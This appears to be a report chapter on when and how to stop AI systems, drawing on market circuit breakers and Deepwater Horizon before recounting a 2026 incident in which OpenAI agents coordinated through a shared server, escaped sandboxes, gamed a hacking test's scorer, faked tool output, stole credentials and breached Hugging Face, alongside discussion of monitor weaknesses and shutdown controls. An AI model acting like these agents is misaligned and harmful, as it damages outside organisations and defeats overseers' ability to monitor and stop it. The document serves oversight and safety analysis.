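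### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of faulty trading software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled with the regulator.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July a technician installed a new version on only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new version reused the setting that switched this function on. Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades and never retested the old function. The server therefore kept sending smaller orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

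Knight's program sent out millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades and left Knight with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails naming the program and the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

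After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, so whoever was watching had to remember the limit. The screen also lagged because so many trades were coming in.

Staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new version from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting the program first would have stopped the unwanted trades while they looked for the cause. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without such guidance, a technician might well hesitate to stop a firm of that size from trading.

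An automatic limit would have stopped trading without anyone having to understand the fault. Knight already had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups. A $2 million limit might have stopped trading when nothing was wrong, because the account held positions from several sources. But the unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times as much, so even a far higher limit would have stopped trading early.

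### Circuit breakers in the United States

A *market-wide circuit breaker* suspends trading in all shares when an index falls by a set amount. US exchanges introduced one in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6 per cent in one day.

Choosing the thresholds took several attempts. The exchanges first set them in points, and the lower one, 250 points, then equalled a fall of 12 per cent. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points, but on 27 October 1997 the new threshold stopped trading after a fall of only 4.54 per cent. Prices fell further when trading resumed, and a second threshold closed the market for the day. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group quotes SEC staff, who found that the Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945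 and saw little evidence that a halt was justified.

After a halt they considered needless, the exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 and raised the lowest threshold to 10 per cent. In May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes, without triggering the breaker. The exchanges then lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent.

Under current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, including on 16 March, one second after the market opened.

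All 9,000-plus listed shares stopped trading on time. A Chicago futures exchange halted trading by hand about a minute later, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in that minute. The Working Group concluded that the circuit breaker had calmed the market without causing harm. Price swings subsided after trading resumed, but they might have done so anyway, and many of the group's members came from the exchanges that run the breaker.

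*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* analyzes detailed trading records and reports that the 2020 halts in trading seemed to help on balance. Prices were more volatile immediately after the halts, but trading also increased, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, however, told MIT Sloan that the market had shown no obvious sign of dysfunction and would probably have been fine without the halts.

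### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its stock-market circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 per cent threshold at 1:12 in the afternoon and the 7 per cent threshold at 1:33. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 in the morning. According to DW, trading resumed for only one minute before the second closure. Investors could trade for about 13 minutes that day.

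The regulator suspended the breaker that night. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. Li (2016) reports that Shanghai's main index rose 1.97 per cent the next day. A single day's rise is weak evidence that the breaker had caused the falls, since the market was already unstable.

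Many traders blamed a *magnet effect*, in which the threshold for a trading halt speeds up selling as prices approach it. Investors who may need to sell know that a halt would stop them, so they sell sooner. Their sales push prices closer to the threshold, which gives other investors the same reason to hurry.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how trading halts affect share prices. In the model, shares become riskier to hold when investors expect to be unable to sell them, so prices have to drop further before anyone will buy. Data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 fitted the model. As the market neared the threshold for a halt, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely and trading increased.

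But prices tend to swing more in any falling market, with or without a breaker. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) therefore compares Chinese index futures during the four days with a breaker with an earlier period without one. Prices were no more likely to fall near the threshold, and ordinary volatility did not change. But sudden jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold, which did not happen in the earlier period. Traders also wanted to trade more urgently, while the number of available offers stayed about the same. This is better evidence for a magnet effect, but it comes from only four trading days, two of which were disastrous.

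The Working Group found no magnet effect, in which a threshold pulls prices down towards it, at 7 or 13 per cent in the United States. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell by 6.07 per cent and turned back before reaching the first threshold. After each of the four halts it fell further, to lows between 8 and 12.2 per cent, but never reached 13. This is some evidence that the 13 per cent threshold was not pulling prices down. It is much weaker evidence about the 7 per cent threshold, because a market can fall faster as it nears a threshold and still keep falling afterwards.

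The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the 2020 halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect would produce. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy said the falls appeared to accelerate towards the threshold, but it also cites the New York Stock Exchange's observation that prices settled after falling about 7 per cent on three of the four days.

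The findings are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on the design. In China, investors knew after the first halt that a further move of 2 percentage points would close the market until the next day. In the US, the second halt was another 6 points away and would last only 15 minutes. Chen advises setting thresholds further from normal price movements in volatile markets, where prices will often reach a tight threshold.

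People can also react to an AI threshold before it takes effect. A developer that expects a regulator to halt training above a certain level of capability has a reason to finish its largest training run first. Announcing a threshold long in advance gives companies time to prepare for it, but also time to finish such runs before it applies.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas and oil rose out of control from the well below it and exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

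The rig had gas detectors, but the crew had set some of them to "inhibited". According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), these detectors still reported gas to a control panel but did not sound an alarm, and the crew used this setting because false alarms woke people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told investigators that managers did not want people woken at three in the morning (Claims Journal, 2010).

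The setting had some justification. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* notes that shower steam could set off a detector, and that the bridge still received the warning. The crew had put a person between the detector and the alarm, as many hospitals and AI companies do to reduce false alarms. But that person had to judge the danger and decide quickly whether to wake everyone.

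On the night of the accident, several gas alarms reached the bridge. The detectors could have shut down the engines automatically, which might have removed a source of sparks, but nobody had set them up to do so. Nobody shut the engines down by hand either, and the bridge crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do it. The second explosion began in or next to an engine room. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in that area.

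The rig also had an emergency disconnect, designed to seal the well and release the rig from it. Nobody tried it until after the explosions. The captain then asked another manager for permission and received it, but by then a supervisor on the bridge had already pressed the button. The panel appeared to show that the disconnect was working, but the signal never left the panel, and the well kept feeding the fire. An attempt before the explosions might have succeeded, because the explosions cut the rig's electrical power.

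Six weeks before the accident, the crew had taken at least 30 minutes to notice a smaller surge from the same well. According to the second volume of the official investigation, which the offshore safety regulator BSEE publishes, a BP geologist responded that the team should discuss any sign of rising pressure at once and "be prepared to have some false alarms and not be afraid of it". BP's rules required it to investigate the delay, but the official panel found no evidence that it had. All but one of the people responsible for noticing the earlier surge were on duty again on 20 April.

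The crew had made false alarms less of a nuisance but had not decided in advance which readings would justify stopping. A silent alarm can be a sensible compromise if the person watching the panel has a written rule for when to stop, the authority to act on it and enough practice to do so quickly.

### What AI systems lack by comparison

Engineers and exchanges can learn from long records of failure. The Working Group could count 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 had fallen by at least 7 per cent. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI agents. But familiarity with a danger isn't enough to prevent it, since drillers had known about surges of gas for generations before the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010.

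Reactors and markets also provide direct measurements, one of the conditions that make on/off control workable. Computers update the S&P 500 every second, but prices are only indirect evidence of the panic and disorderly trading that concern exchanges. A large fall may be a sensible response to bad news. Chen suggests that regulators look for more direct evidence of disorder instead of relying on price alone. AI developers have a worse version of this problem when they try to measure a new model's capabilities.

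Regular testing is easier for AI developers to copy. The organisations that distribute US share prices test the circuit breaker four times a year, and each exchange has to take part in at least two tests. The Working Group wanted important trading firms to join at least once a year and confirm that they had tried to receive the halt messages and resume trading. An AI company could also rehearse cutting off its agents, though a model that detects the rehearsal may behave differently in a real shutdown.

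Switching something off doesn't always make it safe. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami knocked out their cooling and three of them melted down. Engineers at least know how much heat to expect and can provide backup cooling. Stopping an AI model may likewise leave programs that it started still running.

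Finally, exchanges practise restarting. After each halt in March 2020, they held auctions to find new prices, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The fourth restart was the quickest, partly because traders had learned from the earlier ones. Futures now resume five minutes before shares so that investors have some idea of prices. Traders can settle on a new price at auction even if nobody agrees why the old one collapsed, but an AI developer has to find out why a model misbehaved before restarting it, because the same weights in the same conditions are likely to produce the same behaviour again.

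## What happened when AI developers had to decide whether to stop?

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Staff saw signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time the work either carried on or resumed within two days. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives dates and often exact times, so readers can compare what staff knew with what they decided.

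### Three signals before the breach

The agents were supposed to work alone, and many were not allowed to use the internet. But they shared a server that supplied software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on this server asking whether other agents had it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own, which turned the server into an improvised message board.

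By 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone with the authority to stop a training run. The team had seen agents break two rules without any obvious damage, and a pause would have delayed work on research models that OpenAI did not plan to release.

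A pause would have been more useful than it seemed at the time, because training was making the problem worse. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. As the run went on, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to find and exploit software flaws. They also recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

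OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. They may have thought that scanning a network was ordinary behaviour for agents whose task was hacking. The agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, but OpenAI's account does not show that the responders knew this. Stopping would probably have cost little, since OpenAI could have run the test again. With invented costs of $500,000 for a rerun and $50 million for a break-in at another company, stopping would have been the better choice if the chance of a break-in was above about 1 per cent.

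Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made the server unavailable, and an alert followed the next day. This time the responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness they had found and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

Responders had seen the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of this response did not know about it or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Schelling described how secrecy can keep intelligence from the people who need it, but secrecy doesn't seem to have been the cause here. The leaders treated the incident as a software flaw, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. OpenAI then put agents back to work on the same kind of task. In the first minutes of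 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter account published the same day, it writes that those signals should have triggered one.

### From the breach to the stop

The first disclosure of confidential data that OpenAI has confirmed happened at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when one of Hugging Face's computers returned the data to an agent. The intrusion continued until 13 July, and OpenAI mentions no alert at the time. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

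The alert that finally led to a stop came on 19 July and concerned unusual use of accounts connected with the shared server. At 17:37 UTC that day, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The delay depends on which event starts the clock:

| Starting point (UTC) | Time until responders began stopping the runs |
|---|---|
| 27 June, alert about the network scan | 22 days |
| 5 July, 19:50, security incident opened | 13 days 22 hours |
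| 11 July, 04:38, first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face data | 8 days 13 hours |
| 19 July, 12:03, last alert | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The activation came too late for Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended six days earlier. There had been about two weeks to act after the June alert, which is a long time in a computer attack. A faster switch would not have helped, because nobody had decided to use one during that time.

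By 19 July, however, agents were moving through OpenAI's own network, so the last five and a half hours mattered too. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. About an hour and a quarter later, they gained full control of one of the underlying machines. The responders knew that the alert was linked to a hacking test, as in June, and did not yet know of any connection with Hugging Face.

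Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI discovered the connection between its investigation and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found during the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them while responding to the attack.

Stopping the runs did not remove what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages. Some of the agents active on 19 July came from a different model and had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left on the server. If staff end a run but leave its files in place, the next run can continue from where it stopped.

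By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of models responsible. But another version from the same family was still running, with little traffic, until OpenAI found it and shut it down on 29 July. The full shutdown took ten days, although the first action came less than six hours after the last alert.

### What the agents were trying to do

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

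The attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat in the ExploitGym test. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

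Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join in. A cap on the effort an agent could spend on each task would have ended some of these runs without anyone having to notice a problem. OpenAI allowed very long runs to measure the most its models could do, and a cap would have made that measurement less useful. It is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

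The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some declined to take part. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as though it had received permission. OpenAI could not have relied on such objections to stop the group.

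The message board also made it harder to stop the agents one at a time. The agent that started the main board passed its research on to another agent with the same task. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the second agent had a larger budget. It went on to direct much of the cheating. If a responder had ended only the first agent's run, other agents could still have used its notes.

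METR and Redwood did not examine the decisions that OpenAI's staff made. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June but says that almost all the records it read came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR writes that, except where the report says otherwise, this left out nothing important to its conclusions. The account of what staff saw and decided in May, June and early July therefore comes only from OpenAI.

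### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI changed what happens when staff are unsure about an alert from its monitoring programs. The most severe alerts, such as one that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment immediately. Under the 30-minute rule mentioned earlier, they are expected to pause it if they still can't tell by then whether the alert is a false alarm.

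OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For Astra, OpenAI also requires monitoring during all other tool use.

Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the activity unless somebody makes a convincing case for continuing, whereas in June the test carried on unless somebody made a case for stopping it. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July and staff had received the page immediately, their 30 minutes would have run out at 12:33, about five hours before the actual stop and more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

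The rule's likely effect on 27 June is less clear. That alert was accurate, because agents were scanning the network. The responders identified the test responsible and saw no need to stop it. Staff following the new rule could reach the same conclusion in 20 minutes and record the alert as a false positive, as a nurse may dismiss an accurate alarm because the patient needs no treatment. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to make clear that an alert isn't false merely because staff can explain it.

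OpenAI plans to list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries, and to set a response for each level of severity. The responders saw agents coordinating in June, which the list would have covered. OpenAI also intends to clarify who decides to pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. This suggests that staff could not always tell who was in charge.

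Some technical controls were also unfinished when OpenAI published its report. OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt tests across the whole company by type of work, agent or test, and a system to end a test automatically if paged staff did not respond "within a short period of time". It did not specify how long that period would be.

Automatic termination of this kind would help if nobody woke up to answer a page, or if an agent blocked the page but not the termination system. Unanswered pages were not the problem in the summer of 2026, since staff responded to the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI's longer-term goal of shutting down severe cases automatically might have changed the outcome in June, if the monitor had rated the alert as severe.

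The rule also depends on an early warning sign. Agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board within 26 minutes of the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's data. If a monitor had first raised the alarm at that disclosure, staff could have followed the rule exactly and still paused the agents too late to stop the credentials from being posted.

### Would the new monitoring have caught the agents?

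OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running then. The monitors it already had at the time were not running on these tests.

The timing is plausible. Agents reached the internet just over three days before the first confirmed disclosure and set up a new message board 16 hours after that. Many wrote openly in their chain of thought about hacking and trying to deceive the scorer. The number of agents misbehaving would also have helped, because real alerts would have outnumbered false ones. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were 6 per cent of them. A monitor that caught 90 per cent of the 1,200 and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the rest would have produced 1,080 real alerts and 19 false ones.

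But OpenAI tested its monitoring on an incident it had already studied. To review old records, it improved its monitors' ability to find the types of behaviour that had occurred in July. Finding that behaviour in the July records is a fairly easy test for a monitor adjusted to recognise it, and OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement went into the system it now uses. It also does not say how many false alarms the system would have raised that week. Staff who receive hundreds of alerts may give little attention to the one that matters.

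Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the claim. Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions the investigation did not cover. A better test would be to freeze the monitor, run it on incidents OpenAI had not used to improve it, and also count its alerts on ordinary days.

The monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found false tool output in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Agents had learned to run one command and make it look as if they had run another, though every case METR saw was a small test. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to fool human readers. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed in these records affected the logs its monitors read.

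According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood announced in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The finding means OpenAI cannot assume its records are complete, though it doesn't show that agents escaped monitoring in July.

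Later models may also reveal less in their chain of thought. Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions there.

OpenAI's claim is believable as far as detection goes. It is less certain that an earlier page would have led to an earlier stop, because staff had received one warning about two weeks before the breach and another more than five days before it.

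### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew both three days later, a decision made by the US government. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

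The government had ordered a partial restriction, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It disabled the models for everyone because that was the only control it could use quickly.

The letter did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but at that point Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

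Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company objected that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially force developers to stop releasing new frontier models. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a clear and fair legal process based on technical facts.

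Access returned after Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. Users had been without it for about 19 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

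On Anthropic's evidence, the order looks like a response to a false alarm. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, although outsiders could repeat its comparison with other models. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, the interruption probably added little safety. It also left users with a new classifier that blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

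OpenAI's responders and the government made nearly opposite choices that month. The responders had direct evidence that agents were misbehaving and could have stopped one test without losing much, but they let it run. The government had evidence of one narrow technique and ordered a stop that affected a product with hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's count. These choices fit the earlier point that a developer may stop too rarely and an official too readily, because neither bears all the consequences of a mistake. Two cases aren't enough to establish that this was the reason, and the government may have had information it did not share.

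Anthropic has since proposed a way to judge how serious a bypass is, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each technique on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would give officials something better to act on than an unexplained concern. But the companies drafting it also sell the models that a high score might take off the market, so a government would want to check the scoring itself.

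### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI had also paused models on its own initiative. In one case, it gave a limited group access to a model while monitoring it, found problems and paused access. It then wrote new tests based on those problems, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under continued monitoring.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. In August the company disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It reported great cost and delays to its research but gave no figures.

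OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, so an 11-day pause would have begun on the day of the incident. In the spring and summer, by contrast, 54 days passed between 26 May, around when staff first saw forbidden internet access, and the stop on 19 July.

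OpenAI also took more care over this restart than over the one on 7 July. It first had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming. It describes no such exercise before the July restart, when it had closed the weakness it knew about and agents soon found another. If it had run one then, it might have found the second weakness before restarting.

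The company said in The Tribune that the exercise revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There could still be a harder way. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided for itself that it had met them. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to question those conditions beforehand.

OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. On 27 June, on-call staff could reasonably have thought a hacking test very unlikely to lead to an attack on another company. Staff who receive a similar alert now should consider such an attack much more likely from the outset.

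## What shutdown mechanisms have been proposed for AI systems?

In July, OpenAI ended test runs, revoked credentials, deleted accounts and disabled file stores to stop its agents. Feldgoise and colleagues sort controls like these into levels, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks it acts through. Different people may control the mechanisms at each level. At most levels, the controls can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many.

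A narrow control causes less disruption, but the operator has to identify the right session, account or chip. An operator who can't do that in time may have to use a broader control, which would also shut down many harmless activities.

### Controls at the developer

A developer that runs its own model for customers has the widest choice:

| Control | What it stops | What else it disrupts | What it cannot reach |
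|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | One conversation or task | The user's unfinished work | The same user's next session |
| Suspend an account | One customer's use of the model | The customer's legitimate work | A new account under another name |
| Stop inference | Everyone's use of one model | Every product built on that model | Copies running elsewhere |
| Return to an older model | Faults that only the new model has | Work that needs the new model's abilities | Faults that both models share |
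| Halt training | Further learning, and tool use during training | The research schedule | Versions already in use |

Software can end a session within seconds of a forbidden request. A developer may wait for several suspicious sessions before suspending an account, which gives it better evidence but delays the suspension. Stopping inference for everyone can also be quick once somebody gives the order, but the developer has to know everywhere the model is running. OpenAI, for example, overlooked one version in the model family responsible for the July attack until 29 July. Cloud companies that sell access to a model also have to stop their copies.

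Returning to an older model makes a false alarm cheaper, because customers still have something to use. Suppose that stopping the service needlessly costs $10 million, returning to the older model needlessly costs $1 million, and either would avert a loss of $10 billion. Under the break-even rule, the developer should stop the service only if the probability of danger is above 0.1 per cent, but can return to the older model if it is above 0.01 per cent. The older model is a safe replacement only if it doesn't have the same fault, and a quick one only if the developer has kept it ready to run. If loading it onto thousands of chips takes six hours, the developer must either stop the service for that time or leave the dangerous model running.

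A developer can halt training when staff can't rule out a false alarm, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires. A halt does little harm beyond the delay, but it won't undo anything the model has already done on other computers.

### Controls around an agent

An agent needs credentials, such as passwords or digital keys, to use an email account or a database. Whoever issued them can revoke them without changing the model. Scribner describes a commercial product that does this, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its task.

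MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible for credentials that the product controls. But an agent may also have stolen other credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and only their issuers can revoke those. Revoking a shared password stops every program that uses it, but a company can stop one agent without stopping the rest if it gives each agent its own credentials.

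Blocking an agent's network access stops it from sending data out or attacking other computers, and cuts it off from its model if the model runs on a remote server. The company hosting the agent, a cloud company or an internet provider can impose the block, and a monitor can trigger it automatically when the agent contacts a forbidden address. The block has to cover every route the agent could use. Blocking the software-package server through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet would have closed that route, but it would also have prevented other agents from installing software they needed.

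Feldgoise and colleagues contrast two incidents. In the first, a criminal is misusing a commercial model, and the developer can block the criminal's IP address or restrict access to the model. In the second, an agent has escaped without the knowledge of the company running it, and several companies may have to use broader controls together. The second incident is harder to handle, partly because the people who can use those controls may not know they need to act.

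### Disconnecting chips and data centres

A data-centre operator can disconnect one chip, a group of chips or the whole building. Cutting the power works even if an AI system has taken control of the software meant to stop it. The operator also has to disconnect the backup batteries and generators that data centres normally have.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutting down an AI system as relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. It finds no technological hurdles to monitoring and restrictions at data-centre level, including chip kill switches. It also lists limits on the connections between chips. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slower connections would hamper training but allow smaller jobs to continue.

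A government order or a cyberattack traced to the building might trigger the shutdown. Cutting off the building may take only moments, but finding the right one can take much longer. Investigators could start from the AI system's internet address. However, *Technical Requirements* warns that the system may have spread to home computers or a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, in which case finding every copy could be impossible. Cutting off a building also interrupts service to its other customers, and a hospital, for example, may not know which building its records depend on.

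### Why published weights have no central switch

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own chips without contacting the developer again, so the developer cannot cut off their access. The developer can withdraw the licence and remove the file from its website, but existing copies will still work. Users can also modify the weights, which makes a copy harder to recognise.

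Even so, some copies remain under someone's control. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, needs about a terabyte of memory. An ordinary home computer has far less, so most people would have to rent data-centre chips to run the model at a useful speed. A cloud company that detected the model could refuse to run it. But this wouldn't stop anyone who owned enough chips, and developers often publish smaller models that run on a single computer.

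The proposals therefore focus on preventing copies from spreading. *Technical Requirements* lists better security for weights, restricted access to dangerous models and limits on publishing them. It also suggests models that run only on particular hardware and models that users can't retrain for dangerous purposes, but gives both ideas its lowest readiness rating, which means they don't yet have a working prototype.

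To decide which models should not spread, Barnett and Scher suggest asking whether the world could still carry out a global halt if a model's weights were public. A developer would have to apply this test before publishing the weights, when it knows least about how people will use the model. A strict version could keep useful models from the public because of dangers that never appear. But a developer can publish the weights later if its fears prove unfounded, whereas it can't recall them after publishing them.

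### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

Some trains have a dead man's handle, which the driver must keep holding down or the train stops. This is a *default-off control*, which stops a system unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. The controls described so far let the system run until somebody stops it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed a default-off control for AI chips. Under the plan in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module that works as follows:

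1. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a digital licence for the chip, valid for a limited period.
2. The module checks that the licence is current and that the chip's built-in software is genuine and up to date.
3. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.
4. The owner has to obtain a new licence before the old one expires.

CNAS mainly wanted to enforce US export controls. The issuer could refuse to renew a chip's licence if its owner had obtained the chip illegally or would not take part in a legally required check. For the check, the owner could use a protected area of the chip to prove, without revealing any training data, how much computation a training run had used. In an emergency, a government could also tell the issuer to withhold licences.

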